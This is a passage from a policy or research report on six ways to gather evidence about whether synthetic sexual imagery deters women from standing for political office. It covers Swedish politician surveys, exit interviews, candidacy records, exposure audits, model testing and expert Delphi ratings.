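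### Six ways to gather the evidence

The thresholds below are suggestions. An organisation could reasonably choose others, provided that it does so in advance.

| Method | Who could run it | Time and access needed | Result that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | A national statistics or crime-prevention agency | Several years; lists of politicians and party members | Women's willingness to stand falls by two points between rounds: commission an experiment to find the cause |
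| Exit interviews | Parties, unions and newsrooms, using an outside interviewer | About an hour per person; names of people who left or refused a role | Two or more people in a year mention synthetic imagery unprompted: review the support on offer |
| Candidacy records | Electoral authorities or universities | Months of analysis after each election; each candidate's sex and district | Fewer women stand in places with a known case than in similar places: interview those who declined |
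| Repeated exposure audits | Regulators or independent researchers | Days per search; a fixed list of names and sites | New live fakes increase: seek their removal and offer help to the people depicted |
| Model tests | Developers and outside evaluators | Days or weeks per model; access to the model and its filters | The model repeatedly makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people: fix it before release |
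| Expert ratings | A regulator or research institute | Weeks or months; the experts' time | Most experts rate the harm as serious, even with low confidence: pay for better evidence |

**Standing panel.** Sweden already has much of what a panel would need. Its National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå) has run seven rounds of the survey that Håkansson used. For the latest round, Brå (2025) asked about 13,300 members of parliament and local and regional assemblies about their experiences in 2024, and about 7,500 answered. Among those who had been victims, 53% of women and 42% of men said it had affected them, and a quarter had considered giving up all their political posts. According to *Politikernas trygghetsundersökning 2025* (Frenzel and Afifi, 2025), the survey has been part of Sweden's official statistics since 2019, and Brå has had a permanent duty to run it since September 2025.

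The main advantage of such a survey is that it provides a baseline. Brå (2023) found that the share of politicians who had been victims stayed level between 2012 and 2022. More of the threats came online, even though fewer politicians were active on social media. Someone who looked only at online threats might have concluded that politics was becoming more dangerous. The fall in social media use could be a sign of deterrence, though politicians may have had other reasons to leave.

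The Swedish survey misses people who never entered politics. To estimate *f*, an agency would have to add party members and people taking courses for future candidates to the survey, then question the same people again after the next election. Each round would need thousands of women to detect a two-point fall in willingness, though fewer if the same women answered every time.

Exit interviews are cheaper and could start at once. The interviewer should first ask an open question about why the person left, and mention deepfakes only if the person does. People may not tell a former employer or party leader the truth, so the interviewer should come from outside the organization. Parties know whom they have invited to stand, so they could use the same interview for people who decline. That would reach some of the women whom surveys of politicians miss.

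Medicine offers a model for collecting such reports. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) describe how an American database of suspected side effects helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys and young men. The system works because patients have symptoms and somebody reports them. A woman who decides against a political career has no equivalent of a doctor to report her decision, but a party could supply some of the missing reports by recording, with her permission, each time a woman refuses an invitation to run. These records would still leave out women whom nobody asked.

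**Candidacy records** show what people did, and many electoral authorities already publish them. They are slow, since the next election may be four or five years away. Researchers would also need to compare many places, since Alizade and colleagues found only one small difference even across thousands of party lists. Researchers should count women and men separately as well as calculating women's share.

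**Repeated exposure audits** would show whether exposure was rising. Shultz needed only five days to search for almost 6,000 politicians, so researchers could repeat the search on the same sites every six months and record the date of each new fake. But an audit can't show whether anyone is deterred, and fear could fall even as exposure rose if people became used to the images. The results would be more useful for deciding where to send help than for estimating *f*.

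**Model tests.** Of the six methods, only model tests can reliably prevent harm before a system's release. Their cost depends on how many models they cover. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one broad set of language-model tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges. A test for fake nudes could be much narrower. A poor result justifies fixing the model, whether or not the model deters anyone, because making such images is harmful in itself.

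**Expert ratings.** When numbers are lacking, experts can rate how serious a harm is and, separately, how confident they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, a Delphi study, with 272 international experts. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements independently, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For deterrence, the group should include people who recruit candidates and women who have declined to stand, as well as AI researchers.

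Agreement among experts can overstate the strength of the evidence, because they may all have read the same few studies. Asking them to rate their confidence separately from the seriousness of deterrence helps to reveal this. If 80% called deterrence serious but most had low confidence, a regulator would have good reason to fund a panel study but not to ban a product. The experts should also say what result would change their minds, so that the next round of ratings can take account of the study's findings.
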